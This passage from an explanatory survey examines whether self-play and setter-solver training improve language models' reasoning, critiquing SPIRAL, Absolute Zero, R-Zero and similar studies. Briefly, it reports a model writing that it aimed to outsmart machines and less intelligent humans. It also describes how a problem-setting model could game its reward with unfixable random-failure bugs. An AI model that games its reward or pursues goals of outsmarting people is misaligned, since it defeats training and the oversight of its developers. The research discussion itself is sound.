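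| Best human design | 60 |

Hillis gave two explanations for the improvement. First, once most networks can sort most sequences, ordinary tests barely distinguish between them, while evolving tests concentrate on the remaining errors. This is the p(1 − p) argument again. Second, evolving tests stopped the population from settling on a design that was nearly right, because tests that exposed its particular flaw would spread.

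This is closer to a matched comparison than most of the famous results in games, but Hillis started the networks with the same 32 comparators that open most of the best human designs. The table also compares only the best network from each method, so luck may account for some of the difference. Coevolution wasn't the only way to do well, since Hugues Juillé's evolutionary search beat the record for 13 numbers in 1995 without evolving any tests. Hillis's parasites also set problems for the networks rather than competing with them at sorting, so the two were not rivals in the way that two wrestlers are.

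In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to compete in pairs. Both their bodies, made of jointed blocks, and the neural networks that moved them evolved. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube, and each scored by getting closer to it than its opponent. Some evolved arms to reach the cube, while others blocked or pushed the opponent. In a companion paper from the same year, Sims evolved creatures to swim, walk, jump and follow a light without opponents, and these also developed a wide variety of bodies and movements. Competition led to ways of dealing with an opponent, but it wasn't needed for the creatures to become inventive.

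### How coevolution fails

Coevolving populations often stop improving. They can cycle through the same strategies, like the learners in rock-paper-scissors, or one population can become too strong for the other to learn from. If Hillis's tests had become so difficult that every network failed all of them, selection would have had no basis for favouring one network over another, just as a learner learns nothing from games it always loses. John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock showed in 2004 that one remedy is to stop giving the highest reward to opponents that always win. This keeps the two populations close enough in ability to learn from each other.

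In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack described a less obvious failure, which they called a mediocre stable state. Both populations' scores look fine, but neither is under pressure to improve, like two chess players who agree to a draw after five moves. Balduzzi and colleagues imagined a game with the same weakness, in which either player can force a tie.

These failures are hard to detect from results within the competition. Two evenly matched populations will each keep winning about half the time whether they improve at the same rate or not at all. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller suggested testing the latest individuals against their opponents' ancestors. This can reveal cycling, but a population that beats all its old opponents may still lose to an unfamiliar one, as KataGo did, so opponents from outside the experiment are a better test.

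### Digital Red Queen

Researchers at MIT and Sakana AI used outside opponents in an experiment with language models. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share one memory, which makes no distinction between instructions and data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code or its own. The aim is to crash the other warriors and be the last one running.

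The scoring rewards both survival and quick kills. In a battle between two warriors, two points are spread evenly over the length of the battle, and the warriors still running at each moment split that moment's share. If one warrior crashes halfway through, it gets half a point and the survivor gets one and a half.

Kumar and colleagues' method starts with a single program, called a warrior. In the first round, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and repeatedly edits new warriors, and the simulator keeps the ones that do best against the original. The winner joins the list of opponents, and the next round looks for a warrior that can beat every warrior on the list. Within each round, the search also keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, based on how many processes it starts and how much memory it uses. Removing this protection for variety made the search do worse. The language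 model itself doesn't learn during the experiment.

The researchers define a warrior's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beats or ties, none of which it faced while evolving. This definition solves the problem of measuring progress from inside an arms race, but it is a narrow use of the word, because even a warrior with perfect generality could only play Core War.

For comparison, they also evolved warriors against a single target that never changed. They ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors, for 1,000 steps each.

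| What the researchers tested | Result against the 294 human-written warriors |
|---|---|
| One warrior written by the language model without evolution, on average | Beat 1.7% |
| All the evolved specialists together | At least one specialist beat or tied with 96.3% |
| One evolved specialist, on average | Beat or tied with 27.9% |

Evolution against a fixed target was therefore very good at producing a warrior that could handle that target, but poor at producing one that could handle opponents it had not evolved against.

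The researchers then ran the full method from 96 different starting warriors. On average, the warriors became more general over the rounds. One resulting warrior, chosen as an example of strong play, beat or tied about 85% of the human-written ones. Warriors that had to beat up to ten previous champions formed 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than warriors that had to beat only the latest one.

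Warriors from separate runs also came to behave slightly more alike, though this was visible only across many runs and their code remained just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence to the way eyes evolved independently in mammals and insects. The convergence also fits the spinning-top theory, in which there are fewer ways to play well than to play moderately well.

The comparison with a static target doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the arms race. Later warriors came from several rounds of search, each starting from the previous champions, while the specialists had only one round. The later warriors usually faced more opponents too. That can't fully explain the result, because generality increased even when each new warrior had to beat only the latest champion, but in that version the search was still longer and the target changed each round. The missing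 control is a warrior evolved for just as long against a fixed, varied set of human-written opponents. If it did equally well against unfamiliar opponents, the benefit would come from variety, and the opponents would not need to evolve.

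## Do language models that play games against themselves reason better at other things?

The language model that wrote the Core War programs didn't learn anything from their battles. In other experiments, language models play the games themselves and train on the results. Transfer is much easier to test in these models than in AlphaZero because they read and write text, so researchers can train one on noughts and crosses and then give it a mathematics exam.

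In 2024, Pengyu Cheng and colleagues published SPAG, an early system of this kind. Two copies of a model played Adversarial Taboo, in which an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word and the defender tries to work it out. They found that the training also improved the model's reasoning on other tasks. However, Liu and colleagues point out that SPAG used only one simple word game and trained on games it had already recorded, so the opponent didn't improve while the model was learning. Liu and colleagues designed SPIRAL to remove both limits.

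### How SPIRAL works

In SPIRAL, one model plays both sides of three games. The games are noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (each player gets one card from a three-card deck), and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources that they value differently.

1. The software picks a game and describes the position to the model in words, including which player it is.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then its move. The software updates the position and asks the same model to reply as the other player.
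3. When the game ends, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Individual moves earn nothing.
4. The software compares each player's result with the usual result for that role. Training then makes the text written in that role more likely if the result was better than usual, and less likely if it was worse.

The usual result is called the baseline. SPIRAL keeps a separate one, b, for each role in each game, and updates it after every game:

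b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

R is the result from that role's point of view, and A, the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the text.

Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses averages +0.2, so the second averages −0.2. Subtracting each role's average from a win's score of 1 gives 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second, because winning is harder when moving second. A single baseline for both roles would settle at zero, since the two players' scores always cancel out, and the model would get credit for the advantage of moving first.

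When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its explanations shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it answered with little more than "bet". Around step 150 of 400, its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. They think this happened because training one network toward two opposite goals makes the signal noisy. *MARSHAL* found that a similar correction made little difference in a cooperative game where both roles receive about the same reward.

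### Which models improve

Liu and colleagues trained five models this way and tested them on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate a larger model's winning games.

| Model | Average before training | After imitating games | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% | 10.5 |
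| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% | 1.4 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The Llama model had already learned to follow instructions and the DeepSeek model to reason at length, and both gained much less. This may be because self-play gives a base model much of what ordinary fine-tuning would also have given it. That explanation is more likely than a lack of room to improve, which may apply to the DeepSeek model but not to the Llama model, since it started with the lowest average of all five.

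A game made out of mathematics problems had a similarly small effect on the same Llama model. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had the model solve a problem, then had a critic point out a real error if the answer was wrong or invent one if it was right. The model had to decide whether to change its answer. After two rounds of training, its score on the MATH-500 test rose only from 49.4% to 51.7%, even though it had practised on the same kind of problem.

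SPIRAL's single-game results also suggest that the games themselves taught the base models fairly little. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4% after training on Kuhn poker alone, achieving nine tenths of the gain from training on all three games. A game with three cards seems unlikely to contain that much new knowledge about mathematics, so playing it probably brought out abilities the model already had.

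Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to habits of reasoning that the games teach. For example, a player who has the lowest card and faces a bet can compare two cases, losing one chip by folding or two by calling. The trained model also worked case by case when it solved an equation, trying n = 0, then n = 1, and so on. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in 290 game transcripts and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

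These figures fit the explanation, but they don't show that the games were responsible. Case-by-case analysis is a common way to solve equations, and it might become more frequent in any model that learned to write longer solutions. Counting the same habits in a model trained without games would help separate the effect of the games from the effect of writing longer solutions.

The game scores also look less impressive in detail. The self-play model beat a Gemini model only slightly more often than an ordinary instruction-tuned model did (59.5% vs. 57.6%). The instruction-tuned model did slightly better on the three training games (49.1% vs. 47.1%), and the self-play model's advantage came from three unfamiliar games (71.8% vs. 66.1%).

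About two fifths of the self-play model's improvement over its base model came from one unfamiliar game, Pig Dice, where the win rate rose from 0.2% to 99.8%. Losing nearly every game of dice suggests that the base model was making one basic mistake, such as playing illegal moves or never banking points. The instruction-tuned model didn't have this problem and won 97.6% of its games.

Still, the self-play model reached this level in about 25 hours on eight graphics processors, without anyone writing problems or answers for it. That supports the narrower claim that self-play saves human labour.

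### Could almost any reward have done this?

The random-reward results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B raise the possibility that SPIRAL's gains had little to do with winning games. *Spurious Rewards* also reports that the model's MATH-500 score rose by 13.8 points when it was rewarded for putting anything in the answer box, and by 24.1 points when it was rewarded for answers known to be wrong.

*Spurious Rewards* traces much of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python code while it reasoned, although it had no way to run the code. The model got 60.9% of problems right when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Every spurious reward made the habit more common, from 65% of answers to around 90%. A later version of the paper attributes the effect of random rewards to the training algorithm, which limits how far each update can change the model. This limit happens to favour responses that were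 already likely, so even random rewards can strengthen a habit.

Games could work in a similar way. A player has to reason and then give a legal move in the right format, so training might mainly teach the model to do that reliably. In *MARSHAL*, a player loses 10 points for an invalid move and can earn at most 4 from a game. Lyu found that most of one measured gain came from models learning to put answers in a box, so a change of format can account for much of a higher score.

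Liu and colleagues reply that uninformative rewards aren't enough, since training collapsed against an opponent that made random moves. They attribute the gains to the improving opponent, since training against fixed language models produced smaller ones.

This reply isn't decisive, because an opponent that moves at random isn't the same as a random reward. Beating a random opponent may be too easy to teach much. The fixed Gemini opponent was too hard at first, and the learner was winning none of its games at step 16, so it had almost nothing to learn from. By step 128 it was winning 37.5%, so the two were fairly evenly matched for part of the training. That makes the Gemini comparison the better evidence, although the slow start may explain some of the smaller gain. The direct test would use the same self-play games but decide the winner by coin toss.

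Liu and colleagues also note that the self-play model kept winning 51–52% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier, which they take as a sign that it faced a steady challenge. But as with coevolving populations, we'd also expect a win rate near half if the model had stopped improving.

Results from other models don't settle the question either, because the effect of random rewards varies so much. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two versions of OLMo-2 the same responses and the same random rewards, and the results still differed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found, in a small artificial task, that the effect depended entirely on the training prompts, and that random rewards on a broad range of prompts badly damaged the model. SPIRAL's Qwen3 models would therefore need their own test.

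Several results do count in SPIRAL's favour. Octothinker, a Llama model with extra training rather than a Qwen model, gained 8.0 points. Qwen3-4B-Base also gained 7.1 points, from 6.2% to 13.3%, on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school students and the newest mathematics test in the set. Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than correct answers changed the score on that test by −0.4 to 4.5 points. According to *Checking the Checkers*, studies of random rewards agree that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful, so newer tests deserve more weight.

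SPIRAL also passes a check that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu recommend. They argue that if reinforcement learning really improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained one is given a few worked examples in its prompt. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The base model scored 30.6% with examples, and the model trained by self-play scored 40.1%.

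### Repeating the experiment

An independent run of SPIRAL produced a smaller gain. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with SPIRAL's official code before testing their own method. The average across the same eight benchmarks rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in the original. Shorter training may explain part of the difference, since their runs took about 30 processor-hours and the original took about 200.

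Luck also affects these scores. The 2024 AIME has 30 questions, and the model got three right both before and after SPIRAL training. Its score on another competition, AMC 2023, fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of two questions out of 40. Liu and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by averaging 32 attempts at each question. SPIRAL raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with more questions, from 67.9% to 77.4%.

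The untrained model's score varies even more between papers. On MATH-500, Liu and colleagues measured 73.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base, Feng and colleagues measured 65.8%, and Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) measured 56.4% in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*. Differences in prompts and settings presumably account for much of this 17-point range. SPIRAL's gain on MATH-500 was 4.8 points, much smaller than this range, so readers can't compare a trained score from one paper with an untrained score from another.

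Feng and colleagues' own method changes what self-play rewards. They argue that a model can win by learning rules such as "King beats Queen", which are no use outside poker. In their system, GPT-4 reads the game transcripts and gives two scores. The first, φ, measures how abstract and well organised the reasoning is, and the second, ψ, measures whether it develops from turn to turn. The advantage becomes

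A = φ × (R − b) + 0.2ψ

A win therefore counts in full if the model reached it by calculating expected values, but counts for little if the reasoning applies only to cards. This method raised the average to 43.3%, or to 40.8% without ψ.

The games and the opponent were the same as in SPIRAL, so the improvement came from GPT-4's judgement of the reasoning. This suggests that winning is a rather poor guide to which reasoning will be useful elsewhere, and that having a stronger model judge the reasoning can partly make up for this.

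### Learning from games without competing

The best-controlled comparison so far separates the effect of the games from the effect of competition. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, first had a language model write 26 new two-player games based on SPIRAL's three. The model wrote only the rules about legal moves, their effects and who wins. Fixed code handled the rewards and hidden information, so the model couldn't get those wrong. A second model then programmed each game independently from the same description, and the researchers discarded any game whose two versions ever gave different results.

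Together with SPIRAL's original games, this made 29 families of games and 336 variants. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the variants against itself. Smaller models then learned to imitate its reasoning and moves, a method called distillation, without playing any games themselves. For comparison, Qwen3-32B produced the same amount of text on SPIRAL's three games and on ordinary reasoning problems, such as logic puzzles and competition mathematics. The table gives the average over 13 benchmarks.

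| Student | Before training | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's three games | 29 game families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 42.7% | 47.9% |

Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate the teacher on ordinary problems raised its score by 15.3 points, compared with 17 points for the full set of games. So most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model's reasoning, and the subject matter made only a small difference. Training on the teacher's moves without its reasoning lowered the score to 28.8%, far below the untrained model's.

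Training on games still worked slightly better than training on the other problems for three of the four models. The games also needed no answer key, whereas the non-game data came from eight collections of problems with known answers. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the games' advantage came mainly from mathematics (45.7% against 40.6%), even though 43% of the non-game data was competition mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the betting and negotiation games involve a lot of arithmetic, because players have to add up hands and bonuses. For the fourth model, Mistral-Nemo, non-game problems beat the 29 game families by 5.8 points, and SPIRAL's three games left it slightly worse than before.

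These results can't support the claim that competition makes learners more capable, because the teacher played itself without learning from the results, and the student learned only from the transcripts. The games supplied varied problems, and that variety helped. With the number of transcripts held constant, going from 4 families to 23 raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%, while adding transcripts beyond about 1,000 made almost no difference.

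Molfetta and colleagues used teachers that had actually learned by competing. They trained a MuZero-style program, which combines a neural network with search, by self-play on each of four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. They then turned its analysis of possible moves and replies into training text for language models. For comparison, a second set of texts came from a simple program with hand-written rules.

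Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 33.9% when it was taught by the rule-following program, and to 36.6% when it was taught by the self-play experts. The program, which had never learned anything, therefore produced nearly four fifths of the gain that the experts did. The experts had a larger advantage in unfamiliar board games, where the model's win rate rose from 15% to 35% with the program and to 45% with the experts.

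The improvement in mathematics again depended on the student. Llama-3.1-8B didn't improve with either teacher, and Qwen3-8B gained 0.1 points from the experts when it could reason at length before answering.

### What self-play adds to distillation

After distillation, Li and colleagues' students did play against themselves. SPIRAL's method worked poorly at first, because with hundreds of variants a separate running average for each one has too few results to be reliable. The researchers therefore estimated the baseline from two sources:

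b = (Kȳ + κm) / (K + κ)

The model plays each variant five times in a batch. For each game, ȳ is the average result of the other four (K = 4). The prediction m is based on the variant's rules and size, using earlier results from all the games, and κ sets its weight. With κ also set to 4, the baseline b is halfway between ȳ and m. For example, if the other four games were three wins and a loss, ȳ is 0.5, and if m is 0.1, b is 0.3. A win then has an advantage of 0.7. The method also subtracts a rough estimate of how good the player's position was at each move.

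| Student | After distillation | Self-play with SPIRAL's baseline | Self-play with the new baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 62.5% | 62.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 70.3% | 72.0% | 73.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 65.1% | 64.9% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 47.9% | 47.3% | 48.8% |

Self-play with the new baseline added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. For Qwen3-4B-Base, distillation had added seven times as much. With SPIRAL's baseline, two of the four models got slightly worse. Both versions of self-play had the same games and an opponent that improved with the learner, so such an opponent was not enough by itself.

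Even these small gains may not come from having an opponent. The non-game problems had known answers, so the distilled models could instead have trained on them without an opponent, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If that had also added two or three points, the benefit would have come from further trial and error rather than competition.

### Agentic tasks and larger models

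Most of these tests are questions with short answers, so they measure reasoning and knowledge but not whether a model can pursue a goal over a long task. *MARSHAL* comes somewhat closer, because it tests models that have to work with others. *MARSHAL* trained Qwen3-4B, a model that could already reason at length, on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and must give each other hints.

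They then tested the model alone and in two systems made of several copies of it. In one system, copies argue for different answers in front of a judge. In the other, called AutoGen, the copies work on the answer together.

| Training | Alone | Debate | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 60.7% | 72.5% | 79.1% |
| Noughts and crosses only | 63.5% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Kuhn poker only | 61.4% | 74.5% | 81.5% |
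| Small Hanabi only | 62.1% | 73.7% | 81.5% |
| All three games | 62.8% | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The model trained on all three games gained 2.1 points when working alone and 3.0 to 3.5 points in the group systems. An analysis of its failures in debate found that it less often ignored the other speakers or strayed from the task. That is some evidence of better teamwork, although the groups were answering mathematics and science questions. The largest headline gain, 10 points on the 2024 AIME, equals three questions out of 30.

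The researchers conclude that competitive games prepare models for debate and cooperative games prepare them for cooperation. The averages support the first claim better than the second. Training on either competitive game led to better results in debate than training on Hanabi, but Kuhn poker and Hanabi tied in AutoGen. If competition were especially good for improving reasoning, we'd also expect Hanabi to do worse than both competitive games when the model worked alone, but it came between them.

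*MARSHAL* also compared self-play with training against fixed expert opponents, including on games the models had not trained on. The model trained against an expert at noughts and crosses became better at that game than the self-play model, but was worse at Connect Four. The one trained against an expert at Kuhn poker scored exactly zero in all five other games, including another form of poker. The researchers attribute both results to overfitting, but scores of exactly zero may mean that the second model could no longer produce legal moves in those games. That would be a failure of one training run rather than a general weakness of training against fixed opponents.

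All the language models trained in these experiments are small, with at most about 13 billion parameters. Frontier models have had far more fine-tuning, and the gains were smallest for models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length. If that pattern continues, training on noughts and crosses or three-card poker would add very little to a frontier model. Longer training on the same games probably wouldn't change this, since SPIRAL's gains levelled off in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Harder games might change it, and *MARSHAL* proposes simulated software engineering and collaborative research as the next training environments. These would also allow a much better test of whether self-play makes models more agentic.

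## What happens when one learner invents the tasks that another must solve?

In noughts and crosses, poker and sumo, both opponents do the same task and each tries to do it better. Learners can also compete by having one set problems that the other tries to solve, as Hillis's parasites did for his sorting networks. This could help with what Leibo and colleagues call the problem problem, because nobody would have to build the learner's tasks by hand. It also doesn't need a game, so researchers can use it to train models directly on mathematics or programming.

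If the setter is rewarded whenever the solver fails, its easiest strategy is to set impossible problems. A setter that builds mazes, for example, can wall off the goal. The solver then fails every time and learns nothing.

### Rewarding regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed adding a second solver. In their method, PAIRED, a setter places the starting point, the goal and the obstacles, and both solvers attempt the resulting maze. The main solver, or protagonist, is the one the researchers want to train. The second, the antagonist, is on the setter's side. The setter's reward is the regret:

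regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

where U is a solver's total reward. The setter and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

Suppose a solver earns up to 1 for reaching the goal, and less if it takes longer. The example below uses made-up scores to compare the two ways of rewarding the setter.

| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Setter's reward for failure | Setter's reward for regret |
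|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| One wall to go round | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long, winding maze | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A setter rewarded for failure does best by walling off the goal, while one rewarded for regret does best with the single wall. Once the protagonist matches the antagonist's score of 0.8 there, regret falls to zero and the winding maze becomes the better choice. This produces an autocurriculum that tends to start with the easiest problems that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves.

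The antagonist's ability also limits the curriculum. If a maze can be solved but neither solver manages it, the regret is again zero, so the setter gets no reward for building it. Dennis and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret, but this training may never reach equilibrium.

The solvers were tested on mazes that people had designed. In one labyrinth, PAIRED's solvers reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for solvers whose setter was rewarded when they failed and none for solvers trained on randomly placed obstacles. In a harder maze, PAIRED's solvers succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. The experiment shows that PAIRED's setter chose better tasks than chance, but random obstacles rarely form anything like a maze, so a simple program that generated solvable mazes might have done as well. *It Takes Four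 to Tango* extends the method to two students and two teachers, and reports better results than other methods on unfamiliar goals in control tasks.

POET, published in 2019, is an evolutionary version of the same idea. It keeps a population of terrains and a population of two-legged walkers, generates new terrains, and tests all the walkers on each one. It discards terrains that fail a difficulty threshold chosen by the researchers, and sometimes moves a walker to a different terrain. Dennis and colleagues object that this wastes a lot of computation. The closest approximation to POET in their maze experiments did about as well as random obstacles, but it used populations without the difficulty threshold, so it wasn't a fair test of POET.

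### Absolute Zero

Language models can write their own problems, and a computer can check many of the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one model as both proposer and solver. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output.

1. The software shows the proposer some of its earlier tasks and asks for a different one. The proposer usually writes a program and an input.
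2. Python runs the program. The software rejects it if it crashes, uses a banned package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output completes the task.
3. The solver sees part of the task and has to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. Python checks the answer, and training updates the model on both roles.

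The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If s is the share of its attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

with penalties for badly formatted responses. A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, and one it never gets right earns nothing. Repeated attempts do the job of PAIRED's antagonist, since a single success proves that the problem is within reach.

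Zhao and colleagues tested the models on ordinary programming problems and competition mathematics, neither of which was among the training tasks. The table compares their results with those of models that other researchers trained on human-written problems.

| Starting model | Training problems | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its own | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
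| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 human-written, mathematics | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 human-written, mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Its own | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 human-written, code | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The researchers emphasise that their best model beat the best previous one by 1.8 points (50.4 against 48.6), but the two models started from different versions of Qwen. Among models that started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, the one trained on the larger set of human-written problems beat the self-play model by the same 1.8 points. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.7, almost the same as the self-play model, which repeats the pattern from SPIRAL.

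The evidence of transfer is stronger for the coding model, which gained 15.2 points in mathematics from self-play on programming tasks. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with an average gain of 0.65 points for models trained on human-written code. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because four of those six models started from the instruction-tuned version, which already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The two that started from the coding model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still much less than the self-play model, although the training methods differed in other ways too.

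Gains grew with the size of the coding model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, rising from 16.0 to 19.2, while a version of it trained on human-written mathematics reached 20.5. The Llama model once wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to outsmart machines and less intelligent humans, which the researchers call an "uh-oh moment". This is a reason to monitor such training, but one passage doesn't show that the model had that goal.

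### Problems without an answer key

Absolute Zero works only where a program can check the answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the checker with a vote. They trained two separate copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the official one. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger earns

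1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agreed.

Training on invented problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 49.9%. Training on human-written problems raised it slightly more, to 50.6%, and training on a mixture of both raised it to 51.0%.

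The improvement didn't last. The 4-billion-parameter model got worse after the third round and a 0.6-billion-parameter model after the first. One likely reason is that the vote became less reliable as the questions got harder. According to GPT-4o, 79% of the official answers were right in the first round and 63% in the third. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest model started to decline while about 70% of its official answers were still right. Huang and colleagues suspect that models' output also becomes less varied when they train only on what they generate themselves.

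Material from outside the model seems to help. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), a challenger that saw a few human-written examples raised an 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics score 3.0 points above R-Zero's. That result matched the performance of a model trained on 20 times as much human data.

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the challenger instead reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. This training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over 11 tests from 35.8% to 44.9%, compared with 39.5% for R-Zero and 40.7% for Absolute Zero when the same researchers ran them. Both of those methods also use machine-made problems, so the comparison doesn't show whether the documents were a better source than human-written questions.

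### Bugs in real software

The best comparison with human-written problems comes from programming. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter Meta model access to real software projects. As the setter, the model deletes code or reverts old fixes until some tests fail, then weakens the tests to hide the bug. As the solver, it sees what the original tests required and tries to repair the program. If a repair fails, the broken result becomes another bug to fix.

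Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. A comparison model had the same starting point, software projects, settings and number of training steps, but trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests. The self-play model scored higher than the comparison model throughout training.

This is close to the single-agent baseline that most of the famous experiments lack. It also tests longer work than an exam question does, since the model has to explore a project, run commands and edit files. The result supports the claim that self-play can save human labour without making the model worse. It is weaker evidence that competition itself helps, because the self-play model also practised reading test suites and writing bugs, which would be useful even without a rival.

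### Does the setter have to compete?

Several of these experiments include a version in which the setter didn't learn to challenge the solver.

| Experiment | Before training | Setter not trained to set problems | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero (mathematics), Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero (mathematics), Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
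| SPICE, Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| SPICE, Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 45.6 | 48.7 |

Between a third and four fifths of each gain remained when the setter didn't learn from the solver's results. The versions without this learning differed. SPICE's untrained setter was a much larger model, and Absolute Zero's setter still changed during training because it shared a network with the solver. But training the setter helped in every case, and it accounted for most of the gain in R-Zero's smaller model.

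In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, varying the tasks helped more than having the proposer and solver compete. Training the proposer added 1.4 points, while showing it earlier tasks so that it would write different ones added 3.0.

Wei and colleagues tested the role of competition more directly with a version that rewarded the setter only for producing a valid bug, regardless of how the solver did. This version did almost as well as the full system. They suggest that a single success rate is too noisy for the setter to learn what makes a bug hard. A solver that practised only on bugs saved from earlier runs did worse, so new problems seem to have helped even though the conflict between the two rewards didn't.

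Researchers also disagree about how hard the problems should be. The p(1 − p) argument implies that the best problems are ones the solver gets right half the time, while Absolute Zero's reward is higher for much harder ones. When Liu, Jin and colleagues tried different rewards in SPICE, Absolute Zero's led to an average score of 40.7%, and two that target 50% success led to 43.6% and 44.9%. But when Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) replaced the reward in Absolute Zero itself with one that peaks at 50% success, in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, accuracy fell by 2%. The best target may therefore depend on the rest of the system.

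A setter that optimises its reward too well could stop the solver from learning. Wei and colleagues point out that it could add a bug that makes a program fail at random 80% of the time, then scramble the code so thoroughly that nobody could find it. The setter would then earn close to its maximum reward forever. It could also keep setting longer multiplications, which would stay difficult without teaching the solver anything but multiplication. This is another problem for Sutskever's claim that self-play requires intelligence "without bound". Wei and colleagues recommend basing the problems on varied real material and limiting how far the setter can optimise its reward.

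### Can self-play go beyond the base model?

Training can raise a model's score by making it more consistent, without enabling it to solve anything new. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@64 is 96%. If training raises its success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@64 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

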